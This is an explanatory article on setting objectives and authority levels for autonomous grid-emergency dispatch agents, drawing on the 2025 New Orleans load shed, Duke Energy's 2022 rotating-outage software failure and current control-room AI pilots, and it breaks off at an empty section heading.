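# Setting objectives for autonomous agents that dispatch electricity in emergencies

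## What happens in a control room during a grid emergency

Dispatching electricity means telling generators, batteries and controllable loads how much to produce or use, so that supply matches demand from moment to moment. Certified operators do this in control rooms, with extensive software support. When supply runs short or a line gets too close to its limit, operators may also shed load, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep the rest of the system running. An autonomous agent for emergency dispatch is software that would make or propose some of these decisions, and its builders must specify its objectives beforehand. A well-documented emergency in Louisiana illustrates what those objectives have to cover.

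### New Orleans, 25 May 2025

On the Sunday of Memorial Day weekend in 2025, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which coordinates the high-voltage grid across 15 states, ordered power cuts in and around New Orleans. Operators switched off about 100,000 customers, according to Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages*. Each customer is a metered account, so the number of people affected was larger. The weather was hot but not extreme. Other parts of the region had spare power, but not enough of it could reach the city. New Orleans is in a load pocket, an area whose transmission lines can bring in only a limited amount of power, so generators inside it must supply the rest. Before the order, according to MISO's *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025), four generating units with 2,654 megawatts (MW) of capacity were out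 for planned maintenance, eight more with 3,867 MW were out unplanned, and a tornado in March had disabled one of the four major lines into the pocket.

Entergy's *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025) gives the fullest timeline. On 22 May, transmission staff at Entergy, the main utility in the area, foresaw the strain. They proposed a reconfiguration, which means opening and closing switches so that power takes a different path. MISO agreed, and at 12:56 pm on 25 May it told Entergy that the plan would relieve the problem entirely. But at about 4:00 pm, MISO's engineers simulated the failure of one more line, a 500-kilovolt (kV) line between Franklin and McKnight that was still working. They found that losing it could overload a smaller line and start a cascade, in which each line that disconnects pushes its flow onto its neighbors until they disconnect as well.

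MISO spent the next twenty minutes looking for an alternative to cutting customers off. At 4:21 (4:20 in Entergy's timeline), MISO phoned Entergy's transmission control center and ordered it to shed 500 MW "in the Slidell and New Orleans areas until further notice". At 4:30, MISO ordered Cleco, a neighboring utility, to shed another 100 MW.

Such an order passes down a chain of command. MISO is at the top as reliability coordinator, and a utility's transmission operators must follow its instructions unless they are physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. Entergy's transmission operators pass the order on, word for word, to a distribution operations center, where staff can open breakers on individual feeders. A feeder is a distribution circuit serving a group of customers, and it is usually the smallest unit an operator can switch off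 remotely.

On 25 May the order was hard to carry out through this chain. Slidell is in Cleco's territory, so Entergy's distribution staff could not cut load there, and their load-shedding software did not have 500 MW available to cut. At 4:25 Entergy called MISO back to ask about the reconfiguration and learned that it would not work. The distribution staff disconnected the first feeders at 4:33. By 4:39 they had cut only 75 MW, and the transmission operators told them to stop and began opening breakers on transmission lines instead, which is quicker but far less selective. At 4:53 MISO reported that the simulated overload had fallen below the critical level. Entergy's two local companies had shed a total of 458 MW. They began reconnecting customers at 6:03 and finished at 10:41.

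The hurry came from a rule that operators must bring the system back inside an interconnection reliability operating limit within a set time, usually 30 minutes. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the mandatory standards for the grid, defines this as a limit whose violation could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading outages. When the 30 minutes began on 25 May is still disputed. Entergy counts 33 minutes from the telephone call. In the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *LPSC B&E Open Session* (2025), a MISO official told the commission that the period had started at around 4:00 and that MISO had used 21 of its 30 minutes before giving the order, which would make the total 53. Entergy also argues that the deadline did not apply to it, because MISO had declared the limit on the spot instead of defining it in advance. Operators can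 tolerate this ambiguity because it makes sense for them to hurry anyway, but software with a 30-minute limit in its objective needs a defined starting point.

### How a grid stays in balance

Power is the rate at which a customer uses electricity or a generator produces it, and grid operators measure it in megawatts (MW). Energy is power added up over time. If a feeder drawing 10 MW loses supply for two hours, its customers go without 20 megawatt-hours (MWh). Overloads and shortages depend on power, while the harm to customers depends much more on how much energy they go without and on who they are.

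A grid stores very little electricity in its wires, so generation has to match demand continuously. The grid's frequency shows how closely they match. Alternating current in North America completes 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz), and conventional generators across a whole interconnection turn in step with it. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency drops everywhere at once; a surplus speeds them up. When the frequency strays too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which deepens any shortage. Batteries can respond faster than most power plants, and NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) credits them with holding frequency closer to 60 Hz in Texas and the West. Demand can also fall suddenly, as it did in February 2025, when a transmission fault led data centers in the eastern grid to drop 1,800 MW, according to Utility Dive's report on a later NERC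 review.

Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure that drives current through the wires, is local, so it can sag in one city while the frequency stays normal. Keeping it up requires reactive power, the part of alternating current that sustains electric and magnetic fields and does no net work. Reactive power travels poorly over long distances, so it has to come from generators and other equipment nearby. MISO's *Transmission System Emergency* (2023), the procedure its operators follow, generally treats an actual voltage below 95% or above 105% of its nominal value as a possible emergency.

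In ordinary conditions, software does most of the balancing. MISO's dispatch system sends new instructions to generators every five minutes, according to Milton (2025) in *IMM Quarterly Report*, a review by Potomac Economics, which monitors MISO's markets. The program searches for the cheapest pattern of output that meets expected demand without overloading any line. It also holds some capacity in reserve to increase output at short notice if a forecast is wrong or a plant fails. Operators can adjust the program's inputs, sometimes with large effects. On 10 March 2025, when the system ran short of generation that could ramp up quickly enough, they entered demand adjustments that hid the shortage from the price calculation. Milton puts the effect on the market at $71 million.

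The overriding rule is the N-1 criterion, which requires operators to run the grid so that it would survive any single contingency, meaning the sudden loss of a line, generator or other piece of equipment. Under this rule, customers in the New Orleans outage lost power to guard against a failure that had not happened. The tornado-damaged line was already out, and the grid no longer had the margin to lose another.

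Operators check the criterion by simulating thousands of possible failures every few minutes. Under MISO's procedure, if the software predicts that a failure would load a line to more than 125% of its emergency rating, an engineer takes a model of the current grid, removes the failed element, then removes the most heavily loaded remaining element and recalculates the flows. The engineer keeps removing elements and recalculating until nothing exceeds 125%. If the simulated cascade results in the loss of 1,000 MW or more of load, MISO treats the condition as a temporary version of the most serious kind of limit. It does the same if the study takes longer than 15 minutes or the model fails to reach a solution. According to Entergy, the 25 May study did not reach a solution, so the order may have been based on this cautious default rather than on a computed loss. An agent would also need a default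 for when its simulator returns no answer, which will probably happen when grid conditions are at their worst.

### Three kinds of emergency

Operators face three broad kinds of emergency, and an action that fixes one may do nothing for another. The table separates voltage from frequency because the two collapse in different ways. The times in the table are approximate.

| Emergency | What is wrong | What helps | Time to act |
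|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of generation | Supply across a region cannot cover demand and reserves | More output, imports, lower demand almost anywhere in the region | Often hours or days of warning; minutes if forecasts fail |
| Overloaded network | A line carries too much, or would after the next failure | Moving generation, switching lines, cutting demand in the right places | Up to 30 minutes for the most serious limits |
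| Voltage collapse | An area lacks reactive power | Local generators and voltage equipment, cutting local demand | Seconds to tens of minutes |
| Frequency collapse | A large plant or tie to a neighbor has suddenly gone | Automatic response from generators and batteries, automatic load shedding | Seconds |

Operators can usually see a shortage of generation coming, because heat waves and cold snaps appear in forecasts, and they issue public alerts of increasing severity. NMPP Energy's *MISO* (2025) reproduces an alert from 23 June 2025 that covered 4 to 10 pm and listed high temperatures and higher demand than forecast among its reasons. Operators then have time to start idle plants, buy power from neighbors and ask large customers to cut back. On 28 July 2025, however, MISO ran short of operating reserves for 40 minutes because its forecasts of demand and renewable output were badly off,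 according to Potomac Economics' *IMM Quarterly Report Summer 2025* (2025). During those 40 minutes a 500 kV line also failed in the south, and operators had to turn down 1,800 MW of generation stranded behind it even though the region as a whole needed more power.

In an overloaded network, location decides everything. Electricity spreads over all available paths according to their physical properties, so cutting a megawatt of demand relieves a given line by only some fraction of a megawatt. This fraction is the shift factor, and MISO's procedure divides by it:

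load to cut = relief needed on the line ÷ shift factor

Suppose operators need to reduce the flow on an overloaded line by 100 MW. They would have to cut 200 MW of customer demand at a location with a shift factor of 0.5, or 1,000 MW at one with a shift factor of 0.1. Where the shift factor is negative, cutting demand makes the overload worse. This is why spare power elsewhere could not help New Orleans.

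Location also limits what operators can do before shedding load. MISO's list of such steps includes emergency output from generators, reconfiguration, and payments or contracts under which customers reduce their use. Milton found that on 25 May some generators did not follow instructions to move into their emergency ranges, and that MISO had not worked out which flexible customers were in useful locations. MISO told the Louisiana commission that about 160 MW of flexible demand was available, but that all of it needed more than four hours' notice.

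Baltimore fared better on 11 August 2025. Failed insulators had disconnected a whole substation, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF shares analysis of August 2025 Baltimore load shed event*. Operators called on flexible demand, appealed to the public and lowered the voltage slightly to reduce consumption. Their studies still showed that outages could cascade across the city, so they shed about 20 MW of load, and about 4,000 customers lost power for 28 minutes.

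These network emergencies are less rare than utilities tend to say. On 26 April 2025, operators shed 140 MW in the Shreveport area, and about 30,000 customers were without power for around six hours, the American Public Power Association reported. The New Orleans event was Louisiana's third in under eight weeks, a state commissioner said in Axios' *New Orleans council to grill Entergy on rolling blackouts* (2025).

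Voltage and frequency collapse give operators the least time to think. When voltage falls, motors can draw more current to do the same work, which lowers the voltage further, and the area may go dark within minutes or much faster. Operators can sometimes act in time, as on 2 April 2025, when they shed 27 MW of load after storms and outages had left low voltages near MISO's boundary with the Southwest Power Pool, a neighboring grid operator. After the sudden loss of a very large generator, frequency can reach dangerous levels within seconds, before anyone has read the alarm.

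### Cutting load by hand and by relay

Operators shed load manually by sending commands that open breakers. Each year Entergy ranks every feeder by how much public safety depends on the customers it serves, so that critical loads such as hospitals are cut last. When there is time, software follows the ranking and rotates the outages, moving the cut from one group of feeders to the next at intervals. On 25 May there was no time for this. Distribution staff cut 75 MW and spared the priority customers, but the transmission operators who took over chose lines by how much relief each would give and whether opening it would do damage elsewhere. A commissioner later complained that some health centers had lost power.

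Under-frequency load shedding is automatic. Relays in substations measure the frequency and, within a fraction of a second, disconnect preselected blocks of customers when it falls below a set value. In North America, this value is typically between 59.3 and 59.5 Hz for the first block. If the frequency keeps falling, the relays disconnect more blocks. Engineers choose the feeders and thresholds long in advance. If an operator has already switched off some of these feeders by hand, the relays have less load left to disconnect.

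A remedial action scheme is also automatic but responds to only one situation. It might reduce a power plant's output the instant a certain line opens, because engineers know that the neighboring line could not carry the full amount. It is fast, and engineers can test it against the conditions they designed it for, but it does nothing or does the wrong thing in a situation that nobody foresaw.

### Agent, objective, reward and hard limit

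An agent might be useful in the gap between fixed automation, which acts in seconds, and people, who need many minutes. At the Louisiana hearing, a commissioner asked MISO how much of the load shedding was automated and whether AI played any role. MISO answered that computers run simulations, while trained people check the results, telephone one another and decide.

An agent here is software that observes the grid and chooses a sequence of actions or proposals. It may be a language model with access to grid data and tools, or a control policy, which is a rule for turning observations into actions, learned by a computer through trial and error in a simulator. A relay responds to one measurement in one way, while an agent that opens a feeder at 4:22 observes how the flows changed and chooses again at 4:23. It could therefore handle situations that no written procedure covers, but it could also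 make mistakes that nobody anticipated.

The objective is the full statement of what the agent should achieve, including its priorities and limits. For New Orleans, a first attempt might be to remove the risk of a cascade within the permitted time, cut off as few people as possible, spare critical loads, share the burden, and follow the operator's instructions. Each part requires a decision about what it means. For example, "as few people as possible" could be measured in customers, megawatts or megawatt-hours, and each measure would lead the agent to cut power to different neighborhoods.

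The reward is the number that a learning agent is trained to increase, and it stands in for the objective. A simple reward for one five-minute interval could be

r = −(cost of generation) − V × (energy not supplied)

where V is a price in dollars per megawatt-hour. Training adjusts the agent so that the expected sum of r over a whole emergency is as high as possible. This reward treats a megawatt-hour lost by a dialysis clinic exactly like one lost by a parking garage, and it takes no account of whether the same district went dark last week. The agent would not be malfunctioning if it ignored both; the formula never mentioned them.

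A hard limit is a rule that the agent may not break for any gain. The agent seeks the highest expected reward among only those courses of action that keep some quantity, such as the loading of a line, within its bound. Dispatch programs often use a penalty price instead, which adds a cost for each unit by which a solution breaks a limit. However high that price is, the program can still break a limit if doing so saves enough elsewhere. But a hard limit can be impossible to satisfy. In the New Orleans case, the system was already outside its limit when MISO's study finished, so no available action would have satisfied a rule against ever being there. For a hard limit to be usable, the designer has to specify how the agent should return to safety, and which limit gives way first if two of them cannot both hold.

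### Four aims that conflict

Emergency dispatch serves reliability, cost, fairness and operator control, and on 25 May these goals conflicted within a single hour. MISO spent most of its 30 minutes looking for a way to avoid cutting anyone's power. That goal was reasonable, but the search used up time Entergy could have spent choosing feeders one by one. An earlier order would have allowed a more careful cut, but that cut might have proved unnecessary. If a designer rewards an agent for avoiding outages but gives no weight to how well it handles the ones that occur, the agent will also delay the order and risk a less careful cut.

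Cost affects decisions well before an emergency. Entergy says that market penalties for long maintenance outages have led it to schedule more of them across two seasons, outside the mild months when demand is low. This saves customers money but leaves less spare capacity. During an emergency, weighing the cost of generation against lost supply requires an estimate of what losing power costs customers, known as the value of lost load, and that estimate is hard to agree on.

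Several groups complained that the outages were unfair. Large industrial customers in Louisiana pay lower rates in return for accepting interruptions, and a commissioner asked why households had lost power while those contracts went unused. Entergy replied that the contracts required notice and that interrupting a customer helps only if the customer is in the right place. That is probably correct as engineering, but it may not satisfy someone whose air conditioning stopped on a hot holiday weekend. An agent that minimized the megawatts cut would reproduce this result every time, because the same people would always have the highest shift factors.

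With operators in control, thirteen minutes passed between the order and the first disconnected feeder. Software could have reduced that to seconds, but part of the delay came from a real disagreement over whether anyone needed to lose power. Entergy's grid model, which showed the neighboring utility's network in less detail than MISO's did, predicted that the reconfiguration would work without disconnecting anyone. An agent running on Entergy's model would have had grounds to object to the order, and one running on MISO's might have issued it sooner. Entergy's operators had to comply whichever model was right, and the company later committed to asking its regional regulator how far they may question a vague instruction before carrying it out.

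## Decide which decisions the agent may take

The designer of an emergency agent should decide which actions it may take before writing its objective, because the objective has to cover every choice the agent can make. Allowing fewer actions makes the objective shorter and easier to check. If the agent can only adjust generators, its objective needs fuel costs and a list of line limits. If it can also open feeders, the objective also needs a value for lost supply, a rule for sharing outages and a list of critical loads. A mistake in any of these additions can leave the wrong people without power.

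*A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual framework for AI agents in energy systems, suggests three criteria for how closely a person should control a decision: how much information the decision requires from different parts of the system, how hard an error would be to reverse, and how long a person has to react. The first mostly determines where an agent is useful, and the other two determine how much it should do without a person.

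### Six emergency actions

The times in the table are rough and vary from grid to grid.

| Action | Can operators undo it? | Time to decide | Can a person approve it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redispatch (changing the output of generators and batteries) | Mostly, with the next instruction; starting or stopping a plant can take hours | 5 to 30 minutes | Yes, but hardly every instruction in every cycle |
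| Switching lines | The switch, within minutes; a cascade that it sets off, no | Up to 30 minutes, or days if planned | Yes, if someone has simulated the result |
| Calling on flexible demand | Partly; a factory does not get lost production back | Hours for many contracts; seconds to minutes for batteries and car chargers | Yes for contracts; for small devices, only by setting limits beforehand |
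| Shedding feeders | The breaker, within seconds; the harm of the outage, no | Minutes; seconds if frequency is collapsing | Yes, if a list of feeders is ready; not in a frequency collapse |
| Rotating outages | As for shedding, for each group in turn | Set intervals, known beforehand | Yes, by approving the schedule |
| Restoring supply | Usually, by disconnecting again; not if the live wire injures someone | Minutes to hours | Yes |

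*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, a 2026 work on regulated sectors, treats an action's reversibility as depending on what it would take to undo it in practice, not on who authorized it. Approval may make a mistake less likely, but it does not stop an outage from spoiling refrigerated medicine.

Redispatch mistakes are the easiest to correct, because the next set of five-minute instructions can usually fix them. One exception is a battery that discharges too early and is empty when the evening peak comes. Sometimes no pattern of output satisfies every limit, and someone has to choose which limit to relax. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent making this choice would exercise an authority that nobody gave it. The violation could also be hard to detect, because the safety check would then use the relaxed limits. Permission to redispatch should therefore not include permission to relax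 limits.

Switching is quick to reverse mechanically, but the order of the steps matters. A sequence can break a limit partway through and still end in a state that meets the N-1 criterion, so an operator has to approve the whole sequence as well as the final layout. In New Orleans, people had three days to study the proposed reconfiguration, and it still failed to relieve the problem on the day.

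Some flexible demand must be called on before anyone knows whether there will be an emergency, because contracts like those in Louisiana require hours of notice. A person has time to approve such a call but may be wrong about the weather. Car chargers and home batteries can respond much faster, but there are too many of them for people to approve each action. People can instead approve limits, such as the lowest charge a driver will accept. An agent that negotiates for this capacity also needs a shared record of commitments. Without one, Zhang and colleagues warn, several agents may promise the same battery to different buyers, leaving less reserve than was promised.

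Feeder shedding is the hardest case, because the time is short and the harm is permanent. Part of the delay in New Orleans came from an order that the distribution staff could not carry out as given. An operator could approve a prepared list much faster than anyone could write one, so an agent that kept such a list up to date would save time without authority to open a breaker. In a frequency collapse, nobody can approve anything in time, and relays already shed load automatically. Zhang and colleagues keep agents out of control loops that act within milliseconds or seconds, because that equipment has to be deterministic and testable.

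Rotation repeats shedding and restoration, but operators know the timing beforehand and can approve a schedule once. If a breaker sticks or a hospital reports that its backup generator has failed, the schedule no longer fits and the decision should return to a person. Restoration is less urgent for operators, though not for customers. Air conditioners and refrigerators all start together when a feeder is reconnected, which can briefly push demand above its earlier level, so restoring too much at once can bring back the overload. Closing a breaker onto a damaged line can also injure a repair crew. An agent can work out the order in which to reconnect feeders and estimate the surge, but a person has to know where the crews are before a breaker is closed.

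### Four levels of authority

For each of these actions, the designer can grant one of four levels of authority:

- Advise: the agent recommends an action, and the operator decides and carries it out.
- Act after approval: the agent prepares the commands and sends them once the operator has approved that particular action.
- Act unless stopped: the agent announces the action and carries it out after a set delay unless the operator refuses.
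- Act alone: the agent acts within limits that people set beforehand, and the operator finds out afterwards.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer services, usefully classifies a system by the strongest thing it does without a new human decision, regardless of the model's size or the fluency of its answers. By this test, an under-frequency relay acts alone even though it has almost no intelligence, while a language model that can diagnose a failing grid but cannot send commands only advises.

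In an emergency, approval and the right to stop an action can both be weaker safeguards than they sound. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes a similar scale for software security, requires approvers to see the evidence and the uncertainty, and to form their own judgment before seeing the machine's recommendation. That would guard against reflexive approval, but it takes time. By MISO's count, it had nine of its 30 minutes left when it ordered the New Orleans cuts, and an operator who first had to reach an independent judgment might have used most of them.

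An agent that acts unless stopped treats silence as consent. During an emergency, the operator may be on the telephone for the whole of a 60-second delay, so in practice the agent acts alone. This level is therefore suitable only for actions that would be acceptable if nobody were watching. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* confines it to reversible actions with bounded consequences. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, also permits unapproved actions at its middle level if there is some means of mitigating the damage. The stricter rule is safer for power cuts, because a backup generator reduces the harm of a mistaken outage only for customers who have one.

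### What control rooms use in 2026

Grid operators now use AI agents to search records, interpret alarms, run simulations and propose plans. None of the control-room systems described below is authorized to switch a line or shed load without a person's decision.

*雄安有个“电力智能管家”* (李, 2026), a report in Hebei Daily, gives the fullest public account of a dispatch agent. The local utility and a grid software company built the agent, which has been on trial since February 2026 in Xiong'an, a new city in northern China. It forecasts the state of the grid up to 48 hours ahead. When several lines fail, it drafts plans for supplying the affected customers by other routes and scores them on criteria such as the number of switches to operate, the loading of equipment and compatibility with protective relays. Dispatch safety rules are hard constraints on its planning. Every instruction must then pass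 a rule check and get a person's confirmation, so in the terms used here the agent acts at most after approval. The system logs the whole process.

All of Xiong'an's performance figures come from the utility. It says the agent has handled more than 20 abnormal events and found 22 weak points in the grid. An operator told the newspaper that extreme faults could take hours to resolve by traditional methods, while the agent delivers a plan within a minute. These times are not comparable, because the plan still has to be confirmed and the switching carried out before power is restored.

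Hangzhou's utility uses an agent called Guangqing in a similar way. *迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员* (张, 张 and 张, 2026), published in Zhejiang Daily, describes how a shift leader used it in early August 2026, when a 220 kV substation was at risk of heavy loading. The shift leader typed in the problem and received a load map and a proposal for moving demand to other equipment. Operators issue the orders themselves, based on the agent's plans. The shift leader said that this saves at least half an hour compared with working out a plan by hand. The utility also says that the agent has made dispatch more than three times as fast and raised supply capability by 18.2%, but the newspaper does not explain how either gain was measured. Saving half an hour on a foreseen overload is plausible and valuable, but it does not show how the agent would perform in a cascade.

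In the United States, the laboratories' best-known systems are still assistants. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes agents, coordinated by language models, that run scheduling and contingency studies and explain the results. Established engineering tools produce the numbers, and the system verifies them before showing them to the user. Argonne's researchers tested it on standard grid models, not in a live control room. eGridGPT comes from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), now the National Laboratory of the Rockies. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposed combining a language model with a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the real grid. By June 2026 the project had an alarm dashboard running on local computers. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presented the dashboard and listed obstacles, including extreme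 cases absent from the training data and utilities' reluctance to use cloud services.

Grid operators have started by using agents for office work close to the control room. California's grid operator uses them to review requests to take equipment out of service, according to Khuhro in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Each night the agents check more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, and human reviewers make the final decisions. These are a vendor's figures, since Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which sells the software. Reviewing these requests is still a sensible place to begin, because planned maintenance had reduced the margin in New Orleans and better review might prevent some emergencies.

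The Texas grid operator was more cautious still. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) listed two current uses of machine learning: forecasting for batteries and large flexible loads, and detecting abnormal prices. It treated real-time recommendations to operators as a future possibility. The Electric Power Research Institute offers utilities an assistant that answers plain-English questions about alarms and ranks the alarms by urgency (EPRI, 2026). In Europe, *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes a first step toward agents that run simulations for transmission operators under mandatory human oversight.

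Small devices are closer to autonomous dispatch. China's virtual power plants pool batteries, chargers and flexible loads so that grid operators can call on them together. They could adjust up to 20.4 gigawatts by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026), though AI does not necessarily control all of that capacity. A supervisor at a utility in Sichuan told Xinhua that AI would schedule when connected cars charge and discharge, within the range and battery level that drivers set.

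Research prototypes have gone further than the deployed tools. *Semantic Reasoning Meets Numerical Precision* (2025) describes Grid-Agent, which combines line switching, batteries and cuts in customer demand to clear violations on standard test grids. Such a prototype may be technically able to shed load, but a utility would still have to decide whether to authorize it to do so.

### A staged deployment

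In a 2026 paper in *Communications Engineering*, Zhu Jizhong of South China University of Technology and colleagues proposed a way to introduce language-model agents gradually. *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架* (朱, 2026), a news report in China Science Daily, describes three stages. Utilities would first add specialized agents for mentally demanding tasks such as forecasting, accident analysis and emergency response, to reduce the load on operators. They would then extend the agents across the demand, generation, security and market desks so that these could work together. In the final stage, a hierarchy of agents would carry out dispatch from end to end under human supervision. Throughout, the agents' output would have to stay within a set of safe actions, and people could take over.

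The stages mainly widen the range of work that agents do. "Human supervision" could mean that an operator approves every action or only that one can intervene, so a utility following the plan would still need to decide how much authority the agent has over each action at each stage. Including emergency response as early as the first stage is reasonable if the agent only advises, because an operator needs more help with 400 alarms on the screen than during a quiet shift.

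Zhu's team would build trust in low-risk situations and expand the agents' control gradually. Zhang and colleagues see a weakness in relying on an agent's record in normal conditions, because it will have to use its authority in rare ones. They would raise its level of authority only on evidence from rare conditions, however long it had run without trouble, and would check the level again whenever its memory or tools changed. This is the better rule for emergencies, but it makes promotion slow, since real cases are few and simulations have to supply most of the evidence.

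### The case for and against autonomous action

Supporters of autonomy cite workload as well as speed. Zhang and colleagues argue that variable wind and solar output forces operators to revise plans more often, while the number of licensed staff cannot keep up. An operator who must absorb a complete new plan every fifteen minutes becomes the bottleneck. They also argue that partial adoption is ineffective, because an agent that only produces a plan leaves the operator to work out the switching sequence and the safety interlocks. California's review agents are some evidence against this, since they do no switching and still save a lot of time, if OATI's figures are right.

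Speed is a weaker reason than it seems for letting an agent act without an operator's approval. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) took an agent trained for fully autonomous line switching and required an operator to confirm its actions. The agent produced proposals in under three seconds, so removing the operator would save only the time spent on review.

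Whether that time is worth saving depends on how often the review catches a serious error. Suppose it stops one harmful action in every 1,000 switching actions, and each harmful action would have cut off 1,000 MW for four hours. Review then prevents an average loss of 4 MWh per switching action. If it takes three minutes while 100 MW of customers wait for reconnection, they lose 5 MWh. With these invented numbers, customers lose slightly less electricity if the agent acts without approval, but if the review caught two harmful actions in 1,000, they would lose less with approval. Choosing between the two requires a good estimate of a very small error rate.

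Opponents also worry that an agent's decisions would be hard to reconstruct. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who said most utilities could not establish afterwards what information an AI system had used and why it had acted. Grid equipment records the sequence of events during a fault, but agents have no standard equivalent. Zhang and colleagues propose saving the input data, retrieved documents, model version and random seed for each decision. Xiong'an's full logs would meet part of this need, and an agent without comparable records should be limited to advising.

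People may also forget how to manage without the agent. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reported that New York regulators had warned of a "growing dependency" on AI at utilities. For agents with high authority, Zhang and colleagues recommend regular drills in which the utility withdraws the agent and measures whether staff can take over in the time available. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) favors assistants that strengthen operators' expertise and leave them in control rather than just watching automation.

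Zhang and colleagues would let an agent manage battery schedules and voltage within set limits, with a person checking at intervals and handling exceptions, and would require approval at checkpoints for redispatch during the day. More cautious engineers would first hand over alarm sorting, simulations and draft plans, none of which moves any equipment. *Agentic AI systems in electrical power systems engineering*, a review of the field, recommends human approval of intermediate steps at first and lighter supervision only after field tests. When the cautious engineers do hand over a physical action, they require it to be reversible and bounded, so they also choose small battery movements and car charging.

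A reasonable starting scope would let the agent adjust batteries and generators within a narrow band unless an operator stops it. The agent would need approval to switch lines, call on large customers to cut demand, shed feeders or restore supply. For rotating outages, the operator would approve the schedule, and the agent would make each change unless stopped. The scope also has to cover approval requests that nobody answers. The agent can wait to restore supply, but if it needs to shed feeders two minutes before a limit expires, waiting may cause cascading outages. The utility has to decide beforehand whether the agent should then act or call someone else.

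## Learn from automation that has already failed

Control rooms already depend on automation that acts without human approval, and investigators have examined several of its failures closely. Five of them bear on emergency dispatch: Duke Energy's rotating outages of December 2022, the Iberian blackout of April 2025, the North American blackout of August 2003, the British power cuts of August 2019 and the Texas outages of February 2021. The automation involved was relays, alarm software, lists of feeders and one scheduling tool, all following rules that engineers had written beforehand. None of it was a learning agent, but an agent would still rely on much of the same equipment and data.

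### Duke Energy, 24 December 2022

The Duke case is the closest to what an emergency agent would do, because the software chose which customers to cut, cut them, and was then supposed to reconnect them. Duke supplies much of North and South Carolina through two companies, Duke Energy Carolinas and Duke Energy Progress. Both ran short of generation when an arctic front arrived on the Christmas weekend. The South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff's *Inspection and Examination Report of Duke Energy Carolinas, LLC and Duke Energy* (2023) estimates that demand would have peaked at 36,543 MW between 8 and 9 am. In that hour, 5,326 MW of Duke's generating capacity was unavailable. Neighboring grids, which were short themselves, had also cut back the power they had sold to Duke.

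Duke had a tool to rotate the outages automatically, so that each group of feeders would be off for only 15 to 30 minutes. An executive told regulators that Duke had used the tool since 2017 and had tested it as recently as 12 December, according to NC Policy Watch. But these were the company's first rotating outages in the Carolinas, Utility Dive reported, so in five years Duke had not used the tool in a real emergency of this kind.

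Software has to do far more to rotate outages than to make a single cut. To cut 1,000 MW for three hours in half-hour turns, a utility needs six groups of feeders with a combined demand of 6,000 MW. It also has to manage five handovers, each time disconnecting about 1,000 MW and reconnecting about as much within a few minutes.

The tool did the first part of the job. At 6:14 am, Duke Energy Carolinas ordered a cut of 400 MW, which the tool carried out at 6:27, and it cut another 300 MW at 7:00 and again at 7:01. When operators requested 300 MW more at 7:54, the tool did not work and they disabled it. At Duke Energy Progress the failure came sooner. The tool cut 600 MW at 6:50 and stopped responding at 6:57, while it was trying to restore load. (NC Policy Watch, which reports that 234 feeders were off by 6:45, puts the failure slightly later. The regulator's times are probably more reliable,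 because it obtained them from Duke company by company.)

Operators then took over. At Duke Energy Progress, they cut another 200 MW by hand, and at 7:52 they cut about 111 MW at the transmission level. Staff had manually opened 269 feeders by 8:00, according to NC Policy Watch. Reconnecting customers took much longer. High winds had damaged other feeders the day before, so staff had to identify the damaged ones and confirm the repairs before switching them on. They also reconnected feeders in sections to avoid straining the grid again.

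In South Carolina, 94,893 customers lost power, for just under three hours on average and in some cases for more than ten. Much of that time was unnecessary. Duke ended its load-shedding order at about 10 am, as WSOC-TV reported, but some feeders stayed off until 4 pm, and the last customers got their power back at 7:34 the next morning. Duke also gave customers the wrong restoration times. Assuming that the rotation was working, it first told them power would return within 15 minutes, then in 30 to 60 minutes. It eventually changed the estimate to the end of the day.

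The South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff traces the failure to two causes. Duke had tested the tool only in simulation, because a live test would have cut off real customers, and the simulated cuts were smaller than those it ordered on 24 December. A software update had also caused problems between the tool and other Duke programs it depended on. Duke has since installed a patch and tested it, again in simulation. The regulator's consultants recommended a chart of which programs depend on which, so that staff know what to retest after each update. An agent would need a longer chart, since it would also depend on a forecast, a grid model and possibly a language model that its vendor updates.

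Measured only by megawatts cut on time, the tool at Duke Energy Progress would have looked successful until 6:57. An agent's objective should therefore count an outage as unfinished until the customer has power again. Before it opens a feeder, the agent should also confirm that staff could close it without the agent's help. To do that, staff need a record, kept outside the agent, of which feeders are open, why, and since when. With such a record, Duke's staff could have distinguished storm damage from deliberate cuts much faster.

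Two earlier decisions had made the cuts larger than necessary. First, Duke did not correct a forecast that was too low. On the morning of 23 December, it projected a peak of 33,273 MW for the next day, about 3,300 MW below the actual figure. It did not update that forecast during the day, although its own meteorologists had warned on 22 December that the load models would underestimate the combined effect of wind and cold. The models used past demand, weather and the calendar, and they had no example of such cold so early in the winter. They are the closest thing to a learning system in the five incidents, and they failed as a learned policy might, by extrapolating badly from ordinary days.

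Duke also did not use its residential programs, which can adjust thermostats remotely and are milder than cutting power. It called on business customers and other programs for an estimated 723 MW of reductions, and at 4:43 am it publicly asked customers to save energy, but some households then lost all their power. A dispatch agent should have to show the operator which milder measures remain and why it has not used them, including on holidays.

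### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

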